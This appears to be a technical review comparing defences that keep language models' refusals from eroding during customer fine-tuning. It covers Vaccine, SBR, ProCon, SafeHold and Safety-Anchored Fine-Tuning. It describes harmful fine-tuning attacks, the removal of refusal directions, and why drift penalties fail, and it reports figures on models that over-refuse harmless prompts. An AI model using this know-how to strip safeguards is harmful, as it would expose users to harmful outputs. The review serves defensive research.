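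Perturbations along the gradient worked better than random noise. They gave a harmful score of 49.0 with a film-review accuracy of 93.6%, while random noise strong enough to bring the harmful score down to 53.6 reduced accuracy to 69.6%.

### The original results

The main test used 1,000 film reviews with varying shares of harmful examples. Each cell gives the harmful score, then accuracy.

| Harmful share | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine |
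|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 / 94.2 | 42.4 / 92.6 |
| 1% | 49.8 / 94.4 | 42.2 / 92.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 / 94.8 | 42.8 / 93.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 / 94.4 | 48.2 / 93.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 / 94.2 | 56.6 / 95.0 |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 points and reduced accuracy by at most 1.8 points. However, most of its advantage was present even when the customer's data was clean. As the share of harmful data increased from zero to 20%, the harmful score rose by 14.2 points with Vaccine and by only 11.4 with ordinary alignment.

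Neither model was safe to begin with. The Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 before it was fine-tuned on customer data. The ordinary model probably started near 50.6, because it scored exactly that at every harmful share when changes to its weights were strongly penalised. If so, Vaccine had made the model about seven points safer before fine-tuning began, and the gap at a harmful share of 10% was also about seven points. At that share, the test gives little evidence that Vaccine made the model more resistant to drift.

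Starting with a safer model doesn't guarantee that its refusals will withstand fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues chose harmless examples for their low conflict with refusal training, yet fine-tuning on these examples weakened refusals even in models that had complied with none of the harmful requests beforehand.

Huang and colleagues also found that reducing the alignment loss did not always make the model safer. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 1 cut the alignment loss at the end of fine-tuning from 0.0437 to 0.0075, but the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. The model could assign a high probability to the safe answers in its training set and still give harmful answers to new questions. Raising $\rho$ to 10 lowered the harmful score to 44.2, but accuracy fell to 89.0%.

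Vaccine runs the model twice at each step, which roughly doubles the time for safety training, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step for Llama-2-7B. It needs only about 0.1 GB more memory. Searching for a new perturbation every 100 steps instead of every step removed nearly all the extra time and raised the harmful score by only 0.6 points.

Searching for a perturbation only once every 10,000 steps still gave Vaccine a harmful score of 53.2, compared with 59.2 for ordinary alignment. The published algorithm applies no perturbation between searches, so such infrequent perturbations should have had almost no effect. Either the code kept applying old perturbations between searches, or scores can differ by several points between runs by chance. If chance explains the difference, much of Vaccine's original advantage could also be noise.

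### Perturbing fewer layers, or the weights as well

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that perturbing all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B was counterproductive, giving a harmful score of 23.8, compared with 14.6 when they perturbed roughly the first 20. Their version, T-Vaccine, trains and perturbs only eight layers at a time, chosen at random but favouring those where the loss on harmful examples has a large gradient. This reduces memory use from 34.3 to 23.5 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

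They used a different set of safety examples from the original test, and their models started out much safer. These are the harmful scores after fine-tuning on film reviews:

| Harmful share | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

This test is better evidence for Vaccine than the original one. All three models were about equally safe after training on clean data, so the gaps further down the table reflect how well each one resisted harmful examples. Average accuracy was 94.4% with ordinary alignment, 91.6% with Vaccine and 92.0% with T-Vaccine. The protection is far from complete, since T-Vaccine's harmful score reached 30 when a fifth of the data was harmful.

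Booster, a related method, perturbs the weights by simulating a harmful training step, then trains the model so that such a step would make little progress. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined it with Vaccine, which takes about four runs through the model per training step. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Afterwards, the combined model refused two of ten harmful prompts, compared with three for Vaccine alone and five for Booster alone. A repeat of the combined run gave four refusals. The experiment is too small to rank the methods, and it can't show how much any of them helped because it had no undefended model for comparison.

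### A test on harmless data

In Vaccine's original tests, clean data did not break the model's alignment. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Vaccine on harmless data that did break alignment. The model's attack success rate was 4.5% before fine-tuning. The table gives the rate afterwards, in percent.

| Method | Medical data | Finance data |
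|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14 | 81 |
| Vaccine | 99 | 94 |
| SAP | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| EWC | 9.5 | 78.5 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 88.5 |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0 | 2.0 |

SAP uses a probe trained on harmful examples to select its perturbations. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, and RepNoise is meant to remove harmful information from the hidden states in advance. None of these methods prevented the collapse on finance data. Vaccine made that collapse worse and also caused a collapse on medical data, where ordinary fine-tuning had done only limited damage.

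The paper attributes Vaccine's failure to perturbations that follow the gradient of the task loss. It argues that when the data contains no harmful examples, these perturbations push hidden states towards harmful behaviour. But Vaccine, as Huang and colleagues designed it, uses the alignment loss and is applied before the customer's data arrives. The paper's description suggests that its test instead applied Vaccine's perturbations during medical and financial fine-tuning.

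Used in that way, the procedure trains the model to keep giving helpful medical answers when its hidden states shift, and nothing in it protects refusals. It could even weaken them, because the shift that most raises the loss on a helpful answer may be a shift towards refusing. A model that learns to answer despite that shift might also answer a harmful request it would otherwise have refused. This would explain why Vaccine did so much worse than no defence, but it needs a direct test. The 99% result is a reason to avoid perturbation training on a customer's own data, but it is probably weak evidence about Vaccine used during safety training.

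Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning also perturbs hidden states, but it searches for the perturbation that most increases the KL divergence between the outputs of the current model and the frozen aligned one. It then trains the current model to stay close to the frozen one despite that perturbation. The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the size limit.

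The method adds a second term, RepAnchor, which is a drift penalty on the layers that change most. A loss with these parts has the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta^{\delta},\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}\big) + \gamma \sum_{\ell \in M} c_\ell\, \|\Delta h_\ell\|^2$$

where $\pi_\theta^{\delta}$ gives the model's output probabilities under the perturbation $\delta$, $M$ is the set of penalised layers, and $c_\ell$ is larger for layers with more drift as measured by CKA. The provider can trade safety against task performance by changing $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

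With both terms, the attack success rate was 2.5% after training on code, 2.0% on finance and 4.0% on medical data. All the published rates are multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 test prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between 2.0% and the original model's 4.5% is only five answers, so the model was probably about as safe as before fine-tuning. It also solved 78% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning. A constraint can improve performance if ordinary fine-tuning damages skills the original model had.

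These results are strong, but the method must be applied during each customer's fine-tuning run, so it loses the main advantage of preparing a model in advance. The repeated search also adds several passes through the model to every training step.

### Lost refusals with almost unchanged CKA

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* also reports where and when the collapse happens. The changes were concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance data, and in layers 18 to 22 for medical data. Most occurred within the first 50 to 250 steps. Yet the mean CKA between the original and fine-tuned hidden states stayed above 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match, whereas Hossain and colleagues saw CKA fall to zero in a guard model that lost its refusals.

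The paper concludes that the model's representations stay intact and that the failure is in how the model turns them into output. This agrees with other evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, but high CKA can't establish that the representations are intact, because CKA is unaffected by a shift away from refusal that all the prompts share.

RepAnchor's squared distance does count a shared shift. If the penalty contributed much to the recovery, that would suggest the hidden states had moved in a way that mattered, despite the high CKA. The published rates reflect both the penalty and the KL term, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

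The result means that a provider still needs to test a model's refusals when CKA is close to 1. Because the collapse is fast, testing should begin early in the run. The vulnerable layers differed between medical and finance data, so a penalty on a fixed set of layers might protect one customer's model but not another's.

The layers that drift most are not necessarily the best ones to train against drift, because small changes in early layers can add up and become visible only near the end of the network. The late-layer changes are therefore consistent with T-Vaccine working better when it mostly left the last ten layers alone.

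### Why the results for Vaccine differ

Apart from the test on harmless data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by similar amounts across studies. With film reviews, 10% harmful data and a Llama model, the reduction was 7.0 points in the original paper and 7.2 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. In the comparison with SBR by Lu and colleagues, it was 6.4. The final scores ranged from 23.8 to 61.4 mainly because the undefended models' scores ranged from 30.9 to 67.8.

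The safety examples probably explain much of this range, since a later defence cannot preserve refusals that the model never learned. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both started from Llama-2-7B without safety training and taught it to answer safely. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, their ordinarily aligned models had harmful scores of 48.6 and 1.0 respectively. Liu and colleagues used an enriched version of the BeaverTails data, from which the model evidently learned to be safe much more reliably.

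Vaccine's effect also depends on the base model. With the same safety examples and 10% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score of Gemma-2-2B from 68.3 to 34.1. For Qwen2-7B, the score was already 2.6 with ordinary alignment, and it was 2.7 with Vaccine. Testing only one of these models would give a misleading picture of how well Vaccine works.

Longer training seems to weaken the protection. On maths problems with 10% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score only from 77.6 to 69.4 when Huang and colleagues trained for about 50,000 steps, but from 69.7 to 34.3 when Liu and colleagues trained for about 2,000. Their different safety examples may account for part of this. However, in a comparison in the original paper that used the same safety data throughout, Vaccine's harmful score still rose from 41.4 to 55.4 when the number of film-review examples increased from 500 to 2,500,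 with 5% of them harmful. Li and colleagues also report that defences applied during safety training weaken when customers train with higher learning rates or for more passes through the data. The provider can cap both, though some tasks need long training to reach good accuracy.

Finally, the tests don't all measure the same thing. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, a Vaccine model recommended positive reinforcement. The classifier behind the harmful score marked this answer as harmless, but a search for refusal phrases, which Li and colleagues use to calculate attack success in several of their tests, would count it as a successful attack. Similarly, Akram and colleagues found that their combination of Vaccine and Booster had the best score from OpenAI's moderation tool but the fewest refusals.

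## How penalty strength trades task accuracy against refusals

A larger penalty weight λ keeps the hidden states closer to those of the aligned model but limits how far the model can adapt to its task. How much accuracy falls depends mainly on whether the task requires the same changes in the hidden states that weaken refusals.

### A hidden state with two numbers

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, and the second one carries refusal. The task loss is lowest when the state moves by $t = (2, -0.6)$, so learning the task perfectly would also weaken refusal somewhat. If $m$ is the actual movement, training with a penalty on the whole state minimises

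$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|m - t\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|m\|^2$$

The gradient is $(m - t) + \lambda m$, and setting it to zero gives

$$m = \frac{t}{1 + \lambda}$$

At λ = 9 the state moves by (0.2, −0.06). The penalty limits the refusal coordinate to a tenth of the shift that would minimise the task loss, but it limits the useful coordinate by the same proportion. Training therefore reduces the task loss from 2.18 to about 1.77, less than a fifth of the possible improvement.

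If the penalty covers only the refusal coordinate, the state moves by (2, −0.06). Refusal gets the same protection, and the task loss falls to about 0.15.

This advantage disappears when the task requires movement along the refusal coordinate. If the target is (0, −2), both penalties give a movement of (0, −0.2) and a task loss of 1.62. For example, a customer might want a security assistant to answer questions that the aligned model refuses.

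Protection also gets more expensive as λ rises. These are the results for the whole-state penalty and the original target:

| λ | Drift that remains (%) | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.77 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.14 |

Anchor prompts can make a penalty selective in another way. Suppose that when training moves the task's hidden states by $m$, it moves an anchor's state by $cm$. The penalty then reduces the task movement from $t$ to $t/(1 + \lambda c^2)$. At λ = 50, harmful training examples with $c = 1$ produce only 2% of the movement they would produce without the penalty, while harmless examples with $c = 0.05$ produce 89%. A large λ can therefore leave most of the harmless task learning intact, provided that the customer's harmless data barely moves the anchors.

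*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. Its method selects training examples that help with the task while keeping the predicted change in the model's outputs on a set of reference prompts within a budget, rather than penalising hidden states. For medical questions, 77% of the candidate examples helped partly through changes that also affected the reference prompts, compared with only 8% for emotional-support conversations. On the medical task, limiting drift reduced the accuracy gain to 1.5 points, compared with 3.3 for randomly chosen examples, but nearly halved the loss on a truthfulness test. On the emotional-support task, the method matched two of the four competing methods and improved maths more than any of them. None of these tests measured refusals.

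### Raising the weight in practice

Lu and colleagues varied λ for SBR, their penalty on the final hidden state, in Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on film reviews with 10% harmful data.

| λ | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.8 | 94.61 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 94.15 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 93.81 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 92.89 |

The researchers describe the harmful score as still elevated at λ = 5 and much lower from λ = 10 upwards. On the 872-review test, the model got four more reviews wrong at λ = 50 than with no penalty, and fifteen more wrong at λ = 200. The four-review difference could easily be noise. Raising λ beyond 50 can add little safety, because the harmful score is already close to the classifier's false-alarm rate.

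In other experiments, a larger weight has made models much less safe. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) propose SafeHold, a defence that uses eight harmful prompts. Its terms include a KL penalty on the probabilities of the first answer token and a loss that trains the model to produce a complete refusal. Using only the KL term, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 300 harmful examples and tested it on harmful coding requests. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% at a weight of 0.6 to 47.2% at 1.5, then rose to 92.4% at 3.

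Unstable training is one possible reason. In the two-number model, each step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta(1+\lambda)$. Training diverges once $\eta(1+\lambda)$ exceeds 2, which happens above λ = 19 if $\eta = 0.1$. The AdamW optimiser rescales its steps, so real training is more likely to oscillate than to diverge. The same problem might explain why LDIFS lost its protection at a higher weight in the tests by Ham and colleagues. Repeating the runs with a lower learning rate would help test this explanation.

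### A strong penalty only at the start

Du and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2 for ProCon, the penalty along the refusal direction. The two smaller weights lowered accuracy only slightly, while the two larger ones reduced the gains on the task unless confined to an early phase of fine-tuning.

Without added safety examples, the light penalty prevented 59% of the rise in attack success rate in LLaMA2 and 65% in Qwen2, but only 13% in LLaMA3. A weight that suits one model may therefore be far too weak for another. The strong early penalty prevented 74% of the rise in LLaMA2, 71% in Qwen2 and 51% in LLaMA3.

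The strong early penalty also worked on GSM8K maths problems when Du and colleagues combined it with 1,000 safety examples. LLaMA2's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, and its attack success rate was 9.5%. With no defence, accuracy was 32.2% and the attack success rate was 51.4%. With the safety examples alone, the attack success rate was 40.6%.

The protection lasts through ten further passes without a penalty, which is surprising because in the two-number model the state moves all the way to the target once λ returns to zero. But a real task may have many solutions. Suppose the task only requires $m_1 - m_2 = 2$, with the squared error as its loss. Starting from zero, ordinary training reaches (1, −1), which weakens refusal. With a penalty on the second coordinate, training reaches (2, 0). The task loss is already zero there, so nothing pushes the state away when the penalty stops.

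This explanation requires the model to learn much of the task during the early phase. Du and colleagues report that task performance improved little in that phase, which is evidence against the explanation, though the training loss may have fallen without a matching gain in test accuracy.

### What accuracy figures leave out

Classifying film reviews and news articles is an easy test of how much a penalty reduces task accuracy, because the answer is only a word or two and a capable model hardly has to change to give it. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of six methods, accuracy on film reviews varied only from 92.6% to 94.6%. Du and colleagues criticise such tasks and report that many defences that do well on them fail on reasoning conversations. One method that freezes layers important for safety reduced LLaMA2's accuracy on their reasoning problems from 66.0% to 59.6%.

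Accuracy after fine-tuning also means little without the accuracy before it. A better measure is the share of the gain that the defended model keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with defence} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy without defence} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

In the tests of ProCon, a defence that blocked all learning would have left LLaMA3 only three points below ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA2 more than 24 points below. Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy before fine-tuning. On their maths task, DeepAlign, which restricts changes to output probabilities, scored 88.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 82.8%. The original model may therefore already have been better at these problems than the fine-tuned one. If so, a provider can infer little from SBR's 82.6% about whether the model could still learn something new. A task from Kaczér and colleagues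 that changes the meaning of arithmetic symbols would be a harder test.

Some experiments measure how well a model keeps its existing skills rather than how well it learns new ones. Tian and colleagues report that models defended with SafeHold solved 48.4% of the HumanEval programming problems on average, up from 42.0% before fine-tuning. The training data contained harmful instructions and refusals but no ordinary programming exercises, so the gain probably came from changes in how the models formatted their answers.

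*RefusalGuard* also tests how well models retain their skills after training on ten harmful examples, and finds that safer methods retain less. For both Llama and Gemma, LoRA was the most accurate on maths, general instructions and science questions, followed by Circuit Breakers, RepBend and RefusalGuard. The safety ranking was the reverse. On science questions, for example, the Llama model scored 70.5% with LoRA and 64.0% with RefusalGuard.

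### Refusals of harmless requests

Task accuracy also does not detect over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences that refused less than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. The same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points on XSTest prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless.

In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose a geometric explanation for why models refuse some harmless prompts. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hidden states of harmless prompts that look harmful lie between the clusters for plainly safe and plainly harmful prompts. Dabas, Chen and colleagues model the refusal of a prompt as occurring when its hidden state's projection along the refusal direction exceeds a threshold. To check this, they subtracted increasing amounts of the direction for each wrongly refused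 prompt until the model answered. Prompts with larger projections tended to need a larger subtraction, with a correlation of 0.63.

Suppose the model refuses requests with projections above a threshold of 5. A harmless question about killing a computer process has a projection of 5.2, and a harmful request has one of 8. If fine-tuning lowers both projections by 1, the model starts to answer the harmless question and still refuses the harmful request. With a drift penalty that holds both projections in place, the model continues to refuse both.

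Penalising drift can also preserve an aligned model's mistaken refusals, which may be numerous. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but only 29% of those in a harder collection, OR-Bench-Hard. Dabas and colleagues retrained one layer to move harmless prompts away from refusal and harmful ones towards it, each in proportion to its projection. The retrained model answered 95% of the XSTest prompts and 76% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. A provider could make this correction before freezing the reference copy.

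Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that these false refusals rose from 63% to 84% as the share of repetitive safety data rose from zero to 40%. ProCon's 1,000 examples make up only about 6% of its data, but Du and colleagues tested safety only on harmful requests, so they would have missed any increase in false refusals. To limit the problem, Xue and colleagues mixed in harmless examples built from the innocent parts of the harmful prompts, which worked much better than mixing in everyday instructions.

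Over-refusal rates depend on what researchers count. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) includes partial refusals, while Tian and colleagues count only full refusals and exclude unusable answers. A model that fully refuses 10 of 250 harmless prompts and partly refuses another 15 would score 10% under the first rule and 4% under the second.

The refusal rate on unsafe prompts matters too, since a model can avoid over-refusal by refusing nothing. For a model trained on one fixed refusal, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports refusal rates of 9.2% on safe prompts and 76.0% on unsafe ones.

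Tian and colleagues' XSTest results for SBR are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-Coder's over-refusal rate was 0.4% before fine-tuning, 20.5% after fine-tuning with SBR, and 48.6% after fine-tuning with no defence, even though the undefended model complied with nearly all harmful coding requests. There is no obvious reason why training a model to help with harmful requests would make it refuse nearly half of the harmless ones. Until someone explains this, the results can't show whether SBR causes over-refusal.

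### Computing costs

To penalise drift on the customer's data, the provider needs the aligned model's hidden states for the same examples, which it can get by running the frozen model at every step. A pass without weight updates takes roughly a third as long as a full training step, which matches the extra time Bach and Tran report for their penalty. Unless the provider uses LoRA, it also needs a separate copy of the model, which takes about 16 GB of memory for 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

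The provider can instead store the reference before training, which saves time if the run makes several passes through the data. The table assumes 1,000 examples of 200 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and two bytes per number.

| What the penalty holds | Stored reference |
|---|---|
| Every hidden state on the customer's data | 52 GB |
| One projection per token and layer on the customer's data | 13 MB |
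| The final hidden state on eight anchor prompts | 66 KB |

The current model must still process the anchors at every step. This added little to SBR's computation because each batch had 32 training examples and only eight anchors. SafeHold also uses eight prompts, but Tian and colleagues trained on one example at a time, so the model processed eight safety prompts for each training example.

ProCon's main drawback is that its early phase lengthens training by about 40% for the Llama models and 160% for Qwen2. Du and colleagues found that adding safety examples typically halved the number of extra passes needed.

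### Choosing λ for an unknown customer

A provider can choose λ in advance by fine-tuning its model on several of its own datasets, which should include tasks new to the model and data with different shares of harmful examples. It would then pick the smallest λ that keeps the attack success rate acceptable in every trial, and check over-refusal and how much of the accuracy gain remains.

Tuning the penalty weight works best when a wide range of weights gives similar results. Lu and colleagues recommend anything from 10 to 100 for SBR and used 50 for all their tasks and models. SafeHold seems much more sensitive to the weight. On DeepSeek-Coder, the default weight of 1 on the refusal loss gave an attack success rate of 34.8%, but halving the weight gave 69.7% and doubling it gave 59.2%. Over-refusal was zero at the default weight and above 20% at the other two. With a range this narrow, the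 best weight for one dataset might work poorly on another.

The trials also need to be harsh enough. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmful examples alone, at twenty times the learning rate that Lu and colleagues used, SBR gave much weaker protection. The average attack success rate on harmful coding requests rose from 52.0% before fine-tuning to 95.1% with no defence and 73.1% with SBR.

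Instead of fixing λ, the provider could fix a drift budget $b$ and adjust the weight during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa(D - b)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the current drift on the provider's own prompts and $\kappa$ sets how quickly λ changes. In the two-number model with a budget of 0.06 for the size of the refusal shift, λ settles at 9 if training on the task alone would produce a shift of −0.6. If that shift would be −2, λ rises to about 32. If it would be only −0.05, λ stays at zero and the customer loses no task accuracy to the penalty. The adaptive weight that Hossain and colleagues use responds to conflict between gradients, so it doesn't enforce a budget this way.

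The provider still has to choose the budget. Jung and colleagues selected theirs on a validation set, and it ranged from 0.00001 to 1 across their four main experiments. A budget on output probabilities has a direct interpretation. If $D$ is the average KL divergence between the aligned and fine-tuned models' answers on a set of prompts, the average probability of a harmful answer to those prompts can rise by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of up to 10 percentage points. A distance between hidden states has no such general interpretation, so the provider has to find out by experiment how much drift to allow.

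## Why small drift does not guarantee retained refusals

A model can lose its refusals even when its hidden states have moved very little, because refusal depends on which part of them has changed, and distance doesn't measure that. How far this undermines a drift penalty depends on what the penalty keeps from changing.

### Rising harm at a constant distance

Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising its distance from the aligned model. They measured that distance in the weights in one run and in the hidden states at every layer in another.

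| Penalty on | Steps | Distance from aligned model | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60 → 600 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 8 → 73 |
| Hidden states | 120 → 480 | about 35 throughout | 12 → 59 |

Training the model on 500 harmless film reviews with no penalty moved it further by both measures, with a weight distance above 2. A model can therefore move less than it would in harmless training and still become much more harmful.

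A hidden state can keep changing while staying the same distance from its starting point. Suppose its second coordinate carries refusal, and early training moves the state by (35, 0). If later training changes the total displacement to (28, −21), the distance is still 35, but the refusal coordinate has fallen by 21.

Lu and colleagues don't state which inputs they used to measure drift in hidden states. If they used harmful prompts, the result applies directly to penalties on such prompts. If they used other text, drift on harmful requests may have grown while the reported figure stayed level. They also averaged the distance over layers, so shrinkage in other layers could have offset growth in the last ones.

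The penalties may also have been weak. The hidden-state penalty had a weight of 0.5. If the code averaged the squared differences over the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, a distance of 35 would add only about 0.15 to the loss. The comparison has no harmful run without a penalty, so it isn't clear how much either penalty restrained the model.

The tests are good evidence that the same distance can accompany very different levels of harm, but they don't rule out that a tighter limit would work. If a model's final hidden states for an input don't drift at all and its output vectors stay fixed, its outputs on that input are exactly the aligned model's. SBR, Lu and colleagues' own defence, also penalises a squared distance, but only for the final hidden state on harmful prompts. The tests are therefore evidence against penalising distance averaged over the whole model, but much weaker evidence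 against penalties aimed at a particular state or direction.

Measuring drift only within a safety subspace doesn't fully solve the problem. In the guard model WildGuard, Hossain and colleagues measured almost the same movement inside their subspace with their penalty (17.17) as without it (17.21), yet the penalty greatly lowered the attack success rate. Their penalty weights some directions more than others, so it may have changed the direction in which the states moved while barely changing the distance.

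Refusal may also be easy to remove because of how models learn it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* describes it as a special case in a sparse region of a model's possible outputs, where training can fit a behaviour quickly and later overwrite it. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions begin with "I cannot provide information". A small change that favours a different opening could therefore remove many refusals at once.

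### Many routes through the weights

Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to redundancy. A model has so many weights that training can usually find another route to harmful behaviour when a defence blocks one. To test this, they trained the model eight times, each time allowing only a very narrow kind of weight change:

$$\Delta W = b\,a^\top$$

where $a$ is a random vector that stays fixed and training adjusts only $b$. The harmful score exceeded 65 in all eight runs, although the weight changes had almost nothing in common, with cosine similarities below 0.01 in size. A defence that blocks a few known directions in the weights would leave many others open.

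The eight runs may still have done the same thing to the hidden states. For an input $h$, the weight change adds $b\,(a^\top h)$ to the layer's output. The random vector only determines how strongly each input triggers the change, while $b$ determines where the output moves. The similarity between two such weight changes is

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(b_1, b_2)$$

Two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles, so this product is close to zero even if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are identical. All eight runs could have pushed the hidden states along one direction away from refusal, and a penalty on that direction might then have stopped them all. Lu and colleagues report only the similarity of the weight changes. Comparing how the hidden states moved would show whether the runs pushed them in the same direction.

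### Holding weights, hidden states or both

Peng and colleagues use an algebraic argument to justify CWAC, which restrains both weights and hidden states. They describe a layer as $y = f(Wh)$, where $f$ is a fixed function applied to each number. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$ and the layer's input by $\Delta h$, the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx f'(Wh) \odot \big(W\Delta h + \Delta W\,h + \Delta W\,\Delta h\big)$$

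They drop the last term, $\Delta W\,\Delta h$, because it is small when both changes are small. A defence that constrains only the weights still lets $W\Delta h$ change the output, and one that constrains only the hidden states still lets $\Delta W\,h$ change it. They conclude that a defence must constrain both.

Dropping the cross term barely affects the argument. The argument concerns cases where one of the changes is close to zero, which makes the cross term close to zero too. With $W = 2$, $h = 3$ and a change of 0.1 in each, $Wh$ rises by 0.51, of which the cross term contributes 0.01. If $W$ instead rises by 1 and $h$ by 2, $Wh$ rises by 9 and the cross term contributes 2, which is too much to ignore.

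A more serious problem is that the two changes aren't independent. For a fixed prompt, the hidden state entering a layer can change only if the weights of earlier layers change, so a defence that fixed every weight would also fix every hidden state. A defence that constrains only weights can fail because it leaves some of them free, or because small changes compound across layers. If each layer enlarged the change it received by 10%, a change made in the first layer would be about 19 times as large after 31 more layers.

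Holding the hidden states similarly constrains the weights. Each layer's output feeds the next, so if a defence holds the states at every layer for a given prompt, the weights can't do anything very different on that prompt. However, any layers after the last held one can still change the answer, and the model may behave differently on other prompts.

Peng and colleagues stress that limiting drift on some prompts leaves a gap for others. Suppose an anchor prompt has the hidden state (1, 0), and training adds the row (0, 5) to the weights. The change has no effect on that prompt, but it adds 3 to the output for a new prompt at (0.8, 0.6). This is a good reason to doubt that a few anchor prompts can preserve refusals for every harmful request. CWAC's weight restriction also depends on a fixed set of harmful prompts, so combining the two constraints narrows the gap but does not close it.

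Peng and colleagues derive an upper limit on the output change that is small only if both $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$ are small. They infer that constraining either one alone is not enough, but this doesn't follow, because a high upper limit allows a large change without causing one. The algebra shows where a defence could fail, but experiments are needed to show how often it does. In Peng and colleagues' own experiments, each constraint alone cut the harmful score by more than half in all four models.

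### Whether safety has directions of its own

Selective penalties work best if refusal depends on directions that ordinary tasks mostly do not affect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none that affected only safety (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

They first took the weight change that had turned each base model into its aligned version and used its main directions as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay inside the subspace. This strengthened what the model had learned, whether maths or harmful behaviour, compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions. The subspace seems to contain directions that strongly affect behaviour in general.

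They also tried to filter the harm out of a dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful. For Qwen2.5-3B, training without a filter raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and the average harm rating from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Projecting out half of the directions gave 65% and 1.69, which removed about two thirds of the maths gain and a little over half of the added harm. Choosing the directions at random gave 64% and 1.57, so the candidate safety directions offered no advantage.

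These results give strong reason for caution about defences that filter weight changes, but the evidence about hidden states is weaker. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions in which a model's hidden states vary across maths problems and across two sets of harmful text. The directions for the two harmful sets weren't always more similar to each other than to those for the maths problems, and the researchers conclude that safety isn't linearly separable in hidden states either.

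Harmful and harmless prompts can be separable even when their hidden states vary along the same main directions. Suppose the harmful prompts have hidden states (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the harmless ones have (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the squared length in both sets, so a comparison of main directions would find complete overlap, yet the second coordinate separates the sets perfectly. Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions, which do influence refusals, are differences between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, and in this example that difference lies along the second coordinate. The overlap still suggests that tasks and refusals share much of the same space, so protecting a large subspace is likely to restrict useful learning too.

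Even a direction that controls refusal is an unreliable measure of safety after training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. They trained some models on the written answers to the safety examples, which were refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. They trained others only to match the original model's token scores on those examples.

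In Mistral, learning the written answers rotated the refusal direction more than matching the scores did, but it also reduced the attack success rate far more, to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, compared with 5.4 points below for matching. In Llama, models that had learned the written answers kept most of their refusals after the researchers removed the refusal direction extracted from the trained model. Training had apparently created or strengthened other ways of refusing, although the researchers extracted the direction at only one layer, and another layer might have given a more effective one.

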